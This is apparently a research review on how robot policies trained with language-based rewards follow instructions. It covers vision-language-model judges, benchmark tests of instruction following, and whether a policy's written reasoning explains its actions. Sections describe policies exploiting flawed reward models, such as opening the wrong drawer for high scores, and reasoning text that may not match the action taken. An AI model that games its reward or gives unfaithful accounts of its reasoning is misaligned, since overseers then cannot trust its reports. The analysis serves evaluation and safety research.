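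An inspector can't check a similarity score like this just by reading the calculation. The calculation is short, but g and s come from networks with millions of parameters, and no single part of those networks deals with the mug's base. The inspector can only feed in pictures, including some of upside-down mugs, and look at the scores, which works for the mistakes they think to test for.

Code has its own drawbacks. Chen and colleagues point out that many of these methods need structured environments or privileged information about the state, such as exact object positions, which a simulator has but a camera doesn't supply. Some goals are also hard to write as code. For "Build a shelter" in Minecraft, a program that recognises every acceptable shelter would be long and probably wrong somewhere. People may also miss mistakes even when they can check every line. In the capture-the-flag study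 by Siu and colleagues, people who read exact specifications judged them correctly only 45% of the time.

Code therefore makes the reward easier to inspect, but the policy it trains is still a neural network.

### ZapGPT: fifty cells and one prompt

In *ZapGPT*, Le, Erickson and colleagues (2025) give a system a one-sentence instruction, and a vision-language model scores the result against the same sentence. They report that a system trained on a single prompt can follow prompts it was not trained on, including prompts with the opposite meaning. If that is right, a reader could predict much of what the system will do from the words of its prompt.

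The simulation places 50 circular cells at random in a square 500 pixels wide. A text encoder turns the prompt into a vector of 384 numbers. A second network, the only part that learns, turns this vector into a grid of arrows, for example five by five. Each arrow pushes the cells in its region, and the computer interpolates between arrows so that the push varies smoothly. The cells have no access to the prompt; they repel their close neighbours and otherwise go where the arrows push them.

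After 500 steps, the program draws the final positions and sends the picture, along with the original prompt, to a vision-language model from Mistral. The model has to describe the distribution of dots and score from 0 to 1 how well the picture matches the user's goal, and this score is the only training signal.

The researchers couldn't compute how a small change in the network would change the score, so they used evolution. In each generation, they started with five networks, made 15 new ones by mixing and randomly altering their weights, ran all 20 and kept the five with the highest scores. Each run lasted 50 generations and used the prompt "form a cluster", and they did 30 runs with different random seeds for each of three grid sizes.

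For the prompt used in training, high scores went with real clustering, at least when comparing the best- and worst-scoring networks. Le and colleagues measured the average distance between cells, which the scoring model never received. In the best-scoring networks for each grid size, this distance fell significantly over a run, while in the worst-scoring ones it changed little or inconsistently.

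They then gave the best network eight new prompts and ran each one 30 times:

| Prompt | Mean score | Standard deviation | Average distance between cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the cells | 0.897 | 0.073 | fell |
| Bring all agents into a cluster | 0.673 | 0.222 | fell |
| Can you organize the objects into one cluster | 0.950 | 0.000 | fell |
| Clustering | 0.920 | 0.047 | fell |
| Could the objects be scattered away | 0.937 | 0.035 | rose |
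| Drift apart from one another | 0.927 | 0.063 | no significant rise |
| Scatter apart | 0.692 | 0.267 | rose |
| Scattering | 0.767 | 0.218 | rose |

All eight means were significantly above 0.5. Le and colleagues conclude that the system learned "an abstract, compositional mapping between language and spatial dynamics".

The scores are weak support for this because they come from the same model that trained the system. Evolution selects for whatever that model scores highly, including its mistakes, so a fair test needs a different judge. Comparing the scores with 0.5 doesn't help much either, because 0.5 is only the middle of the scale. The comparison needs the score the model would give to cells that ignored the prompt.

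The prompt "Drift apart from one another" scored 0.927 although the cells did not move significantly further apart. "Scatter apart" and "Scattering" scored much lower, even though the cells did spread out. This is probably because the judge receives only the final picture. Cells placed at random in the square start about 260 pixels apart on average, so they already look scattered, and the judge has no earlier picture to compare with the final one. Another prompt scored exactly 0.950 in all 30 runs, each with its own random start, which also suggests that the score depended on little beyond the picture's general look.

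The distance measurements are better evidence, since they don't depend on the judge. They show that all four clustering prompts produced clusters and three of the four scattering prompts spread the cells out. The clustering results are easy to explain, because the encoder gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors and the network turns similar vectors into similar arrows.

The scattering result is more surprising, but the network may not have needed to learn anything about scattering to produce it. Training fixed the arrows for one vector and did not constrain the arrows for distant vectors. Arrows that don't happen to point towards a common centre will push cells to the walls and corners over 500 steps. Le and colleagues saw roughly this, with cells often gathering in several groups around the edge. They attribute it to the limited space, but an arbitrary set of arrows might have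 the same effect.

Testing unrelated prompts would help tell these explanations apart. If "make a cup of tea" also sent the cells to the edges, spreading out would be the network's response to any prompt far from "form a cluster". All eight prompts were about clustering or scattering, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The same group had foreseen part of the problem in an earlier version, *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* (Le, Erikson and colleagues, 2025). There, the judge answered with a single word, "clustering" or "scattering", and a match earned a reward. The group wanted to move to free-form language but warned that a score based on text vectors might rate the caption "cells are spreading out" as close to "form a cluster", because both are about the same subject.

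### Xenobots: a judge checked against measurements

A later study from the group, *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026), deals with several of these weaknesses. It used an archive of 155 recordings of xenobots, which are small swimming clumps of frog cells with no nervous system. Each recording shows a different xenobot before and after one electrical pulse. The pulses lasted between 1 and 327 seconds, and duration was the only setting that varied systematically.

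Before using any language, they tracked the xenobots with two independent methods and measured the effects of the pulse. When the pulse began, 121 xenobots were moving. Of these, none of the 22 given a pulse of 30 seconds or less stopped in the ten minutes after it, but 17 of the 19 given more than 220 seconds did. Xenobots sometimes moved faster after a short pulse. The direction of turning reversed in about 17% of cases, regardless of the pulse's duration.

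The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model that accepts images. A new session for each xenobot received plots of the xenobot's speed and path before and after the pulse, but not the pulse duration or any measured results. The model then scored how well the behaviour matched each of 176 instructions, such as "Bring the creature to a stop."

Le and colleagues compared these scores with the measurements using the AUC, which is the probability that a xenobot that showed the behaviour gets a higher score than one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The judge's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.98 across the eight behaviours when the plots contained the relevant information. When the plots left out turning direction, its AUC for reversed turning was 0.42, and adding turning direction raised it to 0.92. The "Drift apart" result may have had the same cause, but for reversed turning the researchers had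 measurements that let them find the problem and fix it.

Disagreements also exposed errors in the measurements. One xenobot paused for about two minutes and then swam on as fast as before. The measuring rule counted it as stopped, but the judge gave it a low score for "frozen".

The learned rule takes an instruction and returns a curve for the probability of the requested behaviour at each pulse duration d:

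P = σ(β₀ + β₁ z(d)),

where z(d) is the logarithm of the duration on a standardised scale and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A text encoder and a small network turn the instruction into the two numbers β₀ and β₁. If β₁ is positive, longer pulses make the behaviour more likely. Trained only on the judge's scores, the rule chose the right dose for all 26 unseen instructions about stopping, continuing and speeding up, including ten negated ones such as "never let it come to rest".

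The score of 26 out of 26 is less impressive than it sounds, because each answer is a choice between two. A curve of this form only rises or only falls, so the best dose is always the shortest or the longest. The result still isn't trivial, because with a text encoder that had no training in logical inference, the rule got only 17 or 18 of the 26 right, including half of the negated ones.

In the study, a rule trained on all eight behaviours predicted the three controllable ones with an AUC of 0.72 when tested on unseen xenobots and unseen instructions, but it stayed near chance on the other five. So an operator who asks for a change of turning direction can learn that no pulse duration will reliably produce it. ZapGPT had no such check, and a high score from its judge could mean either that the prompt worked or that the cells happened to look right.

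The study has considerable limits. The archive has no recordings of xenobots without a pulse, so nobody knows what they would have done if left alone. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and haven't yet tested the chosen doses on new xenobots.

Anyone can plot the rule's curve for a given instruction and see what the rule will do, which the other systems here don't allow. But the curve is readable because the researchers restricted the output to two numbers, not because the input is a sentence.

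### When the policy exploits the score

A judge may be accurate on existing recordings and still be a bad reward, because training searches for behaviour that scores well. If some failures score highly, the policy can learn to produce them. In 2023 Baumli and colleagues looked for this problem and didn't find it within their training budget. The judge's reward was consistently too high, but the true reward rose along with it.

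Studies have found that a reward based on a written goal can favour behaviour that does not achieve the goal. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), agents playing the video game Montezuma received reward for falling off cliffs when the goal was to fetch a key and leave the room. The study also found that rewarding wrong behaviour harmed learning more than failing to reward right behaviour. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's reward for a nut-assembly task collected plenty of reward but never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports similar errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

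Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, documented a case that is much harder to notice than a policy that never succeeds. They started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and succeeded 17.2% of the time. They trained it further on scores from Robometer, a model that takes eight frames of a run and the instruction and returns a probability of success. For comparison, they trained other copies on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each reward.

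| Reward used for further training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

With Robometer, success rose by about ten points, and so did the share of runs in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have missed the second increase. Testing beforehand whether the reward model could tell successes from failures wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because Robometer did so with an AUC of 0.85. Most failures are runs in which little happens, and Robometer scored those low. Its AUC for separating successes from wrong-drawer runs was only 0.54.

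Luo and colleagues also scored existing runs with an instruction that named the upper drawer. Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. The scores depended on opening a drawer, but not on which drawer the instruction named. So although the written goal was "open the middle drawer", the reward was in effect closer to "open a drawer".

The mathematics explains why both outcomes grew. Suppose that training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy then produces each run τ with probability

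π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ) / β),

which makes high-scoring runs more common and low-scoring runs rarer. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average over all runs. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32. That puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. Training therefore replaced those failures with successes and with wrong-drawer runs alike, and it didn't matter that successes scored slightly higher.

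Engineers can check a reward before training by running the initial policy a few hundred times, sorting the runs by outcome, scoring them and seeing whether any type of failure scores above the runs it could replace. This check gave the right prediction in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole policy, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. Engineers can therefore predict something about the policy by inspecting how the reward scores the policy's own mistakes, whereas reading the instruction would have given the wrong forecast.

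To fix this, the program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position after each simulated run, redraws the frames and has Robometer score them. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the new frames show it as it was at the start. On the real robot, policies trained on these scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

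### Why a correct reward still doesn't describe the policy

Even if the scores match the sentence perfectly, the reward affects the policy only through the situations that come up in training. If two policies act identically in all of those situations, any reward gives them the same total, so it can't favour the one that a reader of the sentence has in mind. The two may still act differently in other situations, and a later section covers cases where a policy then competently pursues the wrong goal.

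Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how easily this can go unnoticed. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside the target cube. The initial policy chose by position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Robometer happened to give higher scores when the robot stacked the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there.

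When the target was in the first position, training on Robometer raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. When the target was in the second position, the same training eliminated decoy stacks and raised success to 88%. The simplest explanation is that the policy learned to take the cube from the second position in both cases. Someone who saw only the second arrangement would have read a clear goal, watched the robot achieve it in most trials, and concluded that it had learned to look for bright red.

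Training on the simulator's record of correct stacks eliminated the decoy stacks when the target was in the first position. But the red cube was in the first position throughout that training, so a policy that always takes the first cube would receive the same reward as one that selects the red cube. The better reward therefore left it unclear which rule the policy had learned.

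## Does the instruction decide what the policy does?

If a policy takes a verbal instruction as input, a tester can keep the scene the same, change the instruction, and see whether the robot behaves differently. Standard benchmarks seldom include this test.

### Why a high score leaves the question open

LIBERO uses the same tasks for training and testing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the instruction, objects and goal stay the same, and only the starting positions shift slightly. Most layouts have only one task, so a policy that stored one movement per layout would do well on those.

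*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) gives an upper bound on the success rate of a policy that ignores the instruction. If a scene has k equally common tasks, the bound is 1/k, which is 10% for ten tasks and 100% for one.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure how much a scene leaves open. They take the entropy of the task T for someone who already knows the starting scene S:

H(T | S) = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s).

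Over LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks, this averages 0.88 bits, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question. The Goal suite's tasks all share one scene, which leaves log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits undetermined. Goal has a quarter of the tasks, so it contributes 0.83 bits to the average. Two Long tasks that share a scene contribute the other 0.05. The Spatial suite adds nothing because its two identical bowls start in a different arrangement for each task, so the arrangement identifies the task.

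A policy can score well on a benchmark even if nobody can give it instructions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a policy trained on LIBERO with the instruction masked. It succeeded in 92.3% of trials, averaged over three suites, compared with 96.2% for the same design with instructions.

### The vision shortcut

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

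P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

The first factor is how likely each action is given only the picture. The second is how well the instruction fits that action in that scene. A vision shortcut occurs when the first factor is so much higher for some actions than for others that the second can't change which action is most likely.

Suppose the demonstrations on one table nearly always took the mug, so the picture alone makes the policy reach for the mug with probability 0.95 and the bowl with probability 0.05. Someone now asks for the bowl, and this request fits a reach for the bowl ten times better than a reach for the mug. The probability of reaching for the bowl becomes

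0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

The instruction has a large effect, but the robot still takes the mug two times out of three. For the robot to take the bowl 90% of the time, the instruction would have to fit the bowl 171 times better than it fits the mug.

Fang and colleagues offer the formula as a way of thinking about the problem, since the network doesn't compute the two factors separately. But the formula shows why training doesn't correct the imbalance. If every demonstration on this table came with the same instruction, those demonstrations contain no information about the second factor. Anything the policy has learned about the word "bowl" must come from other scenes or from the pretraining of its vision-language model.

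### Taking the instruction away

Fang and colleagues first ran three policies on LIBERO with the instruction removed. OpenVLA-OFT is an open policy with seven billion parameters, and π0 is the predecessor of π0.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Images and instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
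| OpenVLA-OFT | Images only | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Images and instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | Images only | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Images and instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| π0 | Images only | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

OpenVLA-OFT did as well on Object without an instruction as with one. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found the same with blank instructions in *LIBERO-Plus*, but they saw the one large drop on Long, whereas Fang and colleagues saw it on Goal. Fang and colleagues' result is easier to explain, because the ten Goal tasks differ only in their instructions.

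The table doesn't rank the three policies by how closely they follow instructions, so it doesn't show that π0 follows them most closely. π0 may never have seen an empty instruction in training, and one could disrupt its behavior even if the particular words never mattered much. Nonsense instructions may instead understate how much the words matter. When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with strings such as "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements as before. This shows that the policy didn't need the words for that task, but not what it would do if given a different, sensible instruction.

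### Asking for something else

A counterfactual instruction is a feasible request for something other than the task the policy learned in that scene. Fei and colleagues tried a few, such as asking for the nearby tomato sauce in a scene where the trained task was to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

Fang and colleagues turned this into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks set in LIBERO's own layouts. Some name an object that had only been part of the background, some name a different target, some have several steps, and 15 involve objects that were absent from the policy's LIBERO training. Each task gets 50 trials. Besides success, the researchers record the grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object that the instruction names. A robot that reaches for the right object and drops it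 therefore still gets credit for its choice. They record both figures for the trained task as well:

| Policy | Touches named object | Touches trained object | Completes named task | Completes trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The columns for the trained task matter most here because they show that the robots were competent even where their success rate on the instructed task was low. When told to do something else, π0.5 still did the trained task correctly in 61% of trials. π0 followed instructions no better than π0.5, even though its performance collapsed when it was given no instruction.

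Results vary widely around these averages. π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials when that object had been part of the background in the Spatial layouts, but in only 6.0% of trials in the Object layouts. Some robots touched both objects in one run, so the rates can add up to more than 100%. A plot of where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials shows one tight cluster under the trained instruction. Under a counterfactual instruction, the grasps are spread over both objects, and with no instruction, most return to the trained object. The instruction does influence the behaviour, as in the Bayesian example, but often too weakly to determine it.

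The policies might have failed because they didn't know the words or the grasps. To test this, Fang and colleagues removed the trained object from the Spatial layouts and repeated the same instructions. Averaged over the first three policies, contact with the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. Part of the rise could come from having one fewer object to bump into or choose from. Still, the policies had the skill to complete many of the tasks they had failed when the trained object was on the table.

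*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the same result outside simulation. In both simulated and real scenes, every policy it covers mostly went for the original target after a valid swap. A later section discusses how that paper and the one by Grant and colleagues look inside the networks for the reason.

### When one scene serves many goals

In the Goal column of the instruction-removal table, by contrast, success fell from over 95% to about 10% or less. So when the image doesn't show which task to do, these policies depend almost completely on the instruction.

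Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, found the same with a policy of only 49 million parameters. They trained one copy with instructions and one without, so neither had to be tested with a blank instruction it hadn't seen in training. Success on the Goal suite was 95.8% with instructions and 9.2% without, while no other suite lost more than 11.2 points. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks in which each scene identifies its task, the copy without instructions did slightly better, succeeding 78.5% of the time against 75.8%.

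They explain the pattern with a sum over the possible goals κ, where s is the state of the robot's own joints:

p(a | o, s) = Σ_κ p(a | o, s, κ) p(κ | o, s).

A policy without instructions has to weight the goals by p(κ | o, s), how likely each is given the scene. If the scene fits only one goal, the sum over goals has one term and the lack of an instruction makes no difference. If it fits ten equally well, the policy in effect picks one at random.

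So a network will learn to use language if the training data make it necessary, but it may not learn much, because ten familiar sentences can work as ten labels. Hou and Zhao tested this on π0.5 with 59 new tasks in LIBERO's existing layouts, after checking that each was physically possible. The success rate was 93.8% on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the instruction named a different object to pick up, the rate was 29.3%. When it named a different destination, π0.5 failed in all 260 trials, including some in the Goal scene, where it does depend on the instruction. It had learned to tell the ten sentences apart without learning that the last few words specify where to put things.

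Richer training can give the instruction more control over the policy. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, built scenes in which several objects are equally easy to grasp and only the instruction specifies which one to choose. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, then tested it on 100 scenes with six objects each, including targets it had not seen in training. It reached the named object in 74% of scenes. When they named a different object in the same scenes, it reached that one in 72%, which shows that the instruction controlled the choice of object.

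The instruction did not determine whether the robot acted. With an empty instruction, or one that named an object that wasn't there, the robot reached for something in at least 99% of scenes and lifted something in about 65%. Someone reading "pick up the banana" could guess fairly well which object the arm would take, but would be wrong to assume that the arm would stay still if there were no banana. The policies also followed location words poorly. In scenes with two objects of the same kind, told apart by phrases such as "left of the cup", the four policies reached the right one in 36% to 51% of trials, no better than chance.

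### A sentence can be tied to a place

*RoboFollow* shows a gap in the test. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on scenes that support up to 16 tasks each, for an entropy of 3.78 bits. In one family of scenes, the objects look alike and the instruction identifies the target by its position relative to something else. On the trained layouts, π0.5 got 99.1% of the points for choosing the right target with the instruction and 16.0% when it was blank, so its choice clearly depended on the instruction.

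When the researchers then swapped the objects but kept the instructions, π0.5 fell to 45.5% and π0 fell from 98.2% to zero. π0 had probably linked each instruction to a place on the table. Changing the instruction while keeping the familiar layout would not reveal this, because the right object would still be in the place π0 had linked to that instruction.

Other experiments gave similar results. When Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing off the table and asked for it, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions for two policies in LIBERO's Object suite to name a different object. Both policies went to that object in at least 99% of runs when it stood where a target had stood in training. When it stood elsewhere, one went to it in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none.

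The instruction controls what the policy does only in layouts it was trained on. Anyone who infers from this control that the policy understands the words will mispredict its behaviour when the objects on the table are rearranged.

### Newer policies

*ManipScope* is also the broadest recent test. It tested twelve policies trained on RoboTwin 2.0, several of them released in 2026, in new scenes with familiar objects and skills. Some of the policies were world-action models, which predict future video along with the actions. In ten scenes, the researchers saved each starting state and replayed it once for each possible target object. A state counted only if the first object the robot moved was the right one under every instruction.

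These results exclude two policies, one because it takes task names instead of instructions and one because it could hardly do its training tasks. The remaining ten passed on 39 of 1,000 states, or 3.9%. Picking objects at random would pass on 16%, because a random chooser gets every instruction right a quarter of the time with two candidates and once in 27 with three. The policies did worse than chance because on 68% of the states they moved the same object whatever the instruction. A tool-using agent built on GPT-6 passed on 44 of 50 states, so the instructions made sense and were feasible.

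An ordinary success rate can reflect which object a policy prefers rather than whether it follows the instruction. In these scenes, the policies succeeded 77.0% of the time when the fixed instruction asked for the smaller of two blocks, which they preferred anyway, but only 1.2% of the time when it asked for the block on the plate. On the three training tasks examined, the preferred object was the one that the scripted demonstrations handled first.

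*RoboFollow* rules out two other explanations. The new scenes did not cause the failures, because on unmodified training tasks five of six policies never moved the blue block first when asked to, in 100 runs. Lack of skill did not cause them either, since nine of the ten policies could do at least nine of the ten related training tasks. But RoboTwin's block tasks never require a policy to use the instruction to choose between objects, so the policies studied had little reason to learn to do so. Even so, in a scene with three colours, LingBot-VA passed on all ten states and π0.5 on six. *RoboFollow* also notes that π0.7's developers report better instruction following after training on more varied data, but none of the comparisons described here included π0.7.

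In a small follow-up, an agent chose the target and one of the robot policies, DM0.5, carried out the movement. DM0.5 alone had succeeded in none of the ten states in each of three scenes. With the agent, it succeeded in seven, six and three. Much of the fault was therefore in the choice of target. Because a separate component now makes that choice, a person could log it before the arm moves. However, using an agent is slow. In the wider benchmark, one using GPT-6 Astra took about twelve minutes per episode.

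Even well-trained policies often complete a task without following instructions about how to do it. For *RoboInF*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote six to twelve instructions for each starting state, varying details such as the route, the order of steps or the part of a laptop lid to push. After training on such variations, π0.5 reached the required end state in 79.3% of trials but met every condition in the instruction in only 52.4%. For OpenWAM, a world-action model, the figures were 70.0% and 34.0%. When the task was to carry an object past a divider by a stated route, π0.5 always delivered the object but followed the full instruction less than half the time. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests that this happens because robot datasets usually attach one sentence to a whole episode, so the words describe the task but rarely the movement under way.

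### Making the instruction count for more

Fang and colleagues propose a fix that leaves the trained policy as it is. Counterfactual action guidance runs the policy twice on the same picture, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond).

Here a_cond is the chunk of actions the policy produces with the instruction, a_uncond is the chunk it produces without it, and ω is the guidance scale. With ω = 0 the robot acts on the picture alone, and with ω = 1 it behaves as usual. Larger values shift its actions further in the direction the instruction already moved them.

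Suppose the mug is on the left and the bowl is on the right. Without an instruction, the policy would move the gripper 10 cm left. Asked for the bowl, it moves the gripper 4 cm left, so the words shift the movement 6 cm to the right, but the gripper still heads towards the mug. Multiplying that shift by ω = 1.5 moves the gripper 1 cm left, and ω = 3 moves it 8 cm right, towards the bowl. These movements are extrapolated from the two runs and neither run produced them, which is probably why high values of ω make the robot clumsy. The researchers settled on 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT.

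The second run can use the same network with a blank instruction, or a separate network trained without language. On LIBERO-CF, the first option raised π0.5's contact with the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and the second raised it to 46.3%. Success rose from 13.2% to 16.8% and 21.7%, respectively. Even with the separate network, π0.5 completed the task it was trained on more often (36.2%) than the task it was given (21.7%). OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Exaggerating the instruction's effect on the output helps little when that effect is small.

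Image generators that use this kind of guidance often take the shortcut of training a single network and blanking out the text at random. Training π0.5 this way reduced its rate of contact with the named object in the Spatial layouts from 39.3% to 9.5%, perhaps because it gave the policy extra practice at acting without instructions.

The obvious remedy during training is to demonstrate more than one task per scene. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of the alternatives. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, the policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no added demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two. With guidance as well, those figures rose to 8, 20 and 30. Adding two demonstrations takes little work, but someone has to know in advance which requests will come up.

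The benefit also shrinks as the training set grows. When Hou and Zhao trained π0.5 on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. With the same five tasks and all 40 originals, it reached only 4%. *RoboFollow* reports that neither guidance nor *LangForce* (2026), a training method based on a similar decomposition, closed the gap on its altered scenes.

### A test an inspector can run

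These studies suggest a procedure that needs no access to the network's internals.

1. Pick a scene from the training data and note which task the policy learned there. Save the simulator state, or mark the positions of the objects on the table.
2. List the other tasks that are possible in the scene. Check that the policy has the skills for them, for instance by taking the trained object away and asking for each of the others.
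3. From the same start, run every instruction several times, because the policy's random noise can change the movement. Add a blank instruction and one that names an absent object.
4. In each run, record which object moves first, whether the robot completes the named task, and whether it completes the trained task. Movement is a better sign than touch, since grippers brush against things in passing; Li and colleagues count an object once it has moved 5 cm.
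5. Count the starting states on which the policy follows every instruction, and compare with random choice. Single runs can flatter a policy. In one two-colour test Motus, a world-action model, succeeded in 40% of its runs but followed both instructions on the same layout in only 1 of 40 pairs. π0.5 did so in 29.
6. Swap the objects and repeat, to find out whether the policy has tied the sentence to a place.

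Fang and colleagues' test on a real arm shows what the scoring in step 4 adds. Three identical white cups stood in a row, and nearly all the demonstrations used the middle one. When asked for the middle cup, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, so a standard evaluation would have reported 90% success. When asked for the left cup, it went for the middle one 8 times and the left one twice, and when asked for the right cup, it went for the middle one 7 times and the right one 3 times. By the earlier measure of instruction control, the instruction and the choice share roughly 0.28 bits of information, out of a possible 1.58 for three cups.

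## Does the text a policy writes before acting explain its action?

When π0.5 is asked for the left cup but reaches for the middle one, the instruction doesn't help explain why, because it names the correct cup. A policy with written reasoning generates text that names an object and the next motion before it moves, so a mistake may show up in the text first. An observer can catch mistakes this way only if the action depends on the text in the way an English speaker would expect.

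### What the text contains and where it comes from

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, brought the method to vision-language-action models. They started from the design of OpenVLA, which normally goes straight from a picture and an instruction to the seven tokens that encode an action. They trained their version to generate six pieces of text first, always in this order:

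1. the task, rephrased
2. a plan for the whole task
3. the subtask to do now, with a short reason
4. a movement such as "move left", with a short reason
5. the gripper's position in the picture, in pixels
6. the name and bounding box of each object

The action comes last. The network generates one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. With z for the text, the policy is

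π(a, z | o, l) = π(z | o, l) π(a | z, o, l).

The second factor still contains the picture o and the instruction l, so the network can base its action on the text, on the picture and instruction, or on any mixture of these. The design does not fix how much each contributes.

Gemini 1.0, not the people who steered the robots, wrote the reasons in the training data after the movements had been recorded. For each recorded moment, a program computed the direction the arm would move over the next four steps. Zawalski and colleagues then gave Gemini that movement, the instruction and a description of the scene, and had it generate a plan and short explanations to match. A policy that imitates these explanations well has learned to produce plausible reasons, which is no evidence that it acts on the reasons it generates.

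The text did improve performance. On a real arm, the success rate across mostly unfamiliar tasks was 66%, compared with 44% for OpenVLA trained on the same robot data. With an unfamiliar camera position, the rates were 64% and 30%. A version that generated only the higher-level text about subtasks reached 48% in both settings.

The text also helped diagnose failures. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of the screwdriver it was supposed to pick up, the policy had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver in its text, so the fault was in recognition and not in the grasp. Zawalski and colleagues warn that such inspection isn't "bullet-proof", because the policy could generate one plan and carry out another, though they found that text and action usually matched.

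The researchers' best-known result is that correcting the policy's text raised its success rate on the three hardest kinds of task from 32% to 80%. A person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT then rewrote the policy's text to fit the remark, and the policy used the rewritten text for the next five steps. Two policies without written reasoning gained less from the same kind of correction, which they received through their instructions.

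This is good evidence that the right text can redirect the arm, but weaker evidence that the text the policy generates without intervention affects what it does. The person corrected information that the policy had got wrong, and a policy might respond to such a correction even if it normally chooses its action from the image alone and its usual text has no effect.

Companies now make a similar case for visible reasoning. Google DeepMind (2025) pairs a planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with an action model, Gemini Robotics 1.5. The planner sends the action model instructions in words, and the action model generates its own reasoning before acting. The company says this makes decisions more transparent. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released a newer planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, for tasks that last several minutes. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models take a comparable approach to driving.

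### Useful text and faithful text

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. In its example, a fallen tree blocks a car's lane. The policy might write that the next lane is clear and the dashed line permits crossing, so the car should change lanes. If that reasoning is faithful, those facts determined the manoeuvre, and the car would have stayed in its lane without the tree.

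They turn this into a causal definition. The text has K steps, and in their own planner K is 3: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a decision such as "turn right" (z₃). Someone overwrites step k with different text z′ₖ and lets the policy continue. The policy is faithful if

p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z₍<ₖ₎) = E[ p(a | z_K) ],

where "do" marks the overwriting, z₍<ₖ₎ is the text before step k, and the average on the right runs over the later steps that the policy generates from the new text. On the left, the policy still has the picture and the earlier text. On the right, only the new text and what follows from it matter. The two sides are equal only if the picture has no other route to the action. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the picture favours going straight on.

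No useful car could meet the definition if it were taken literally. "Turn right" doesn't describe the curve of the road, so the policy needs the camera to follow that curve. Under a workable version, the text would determine which manoeuvre the car makes, and the camera image would determine its exact shape.

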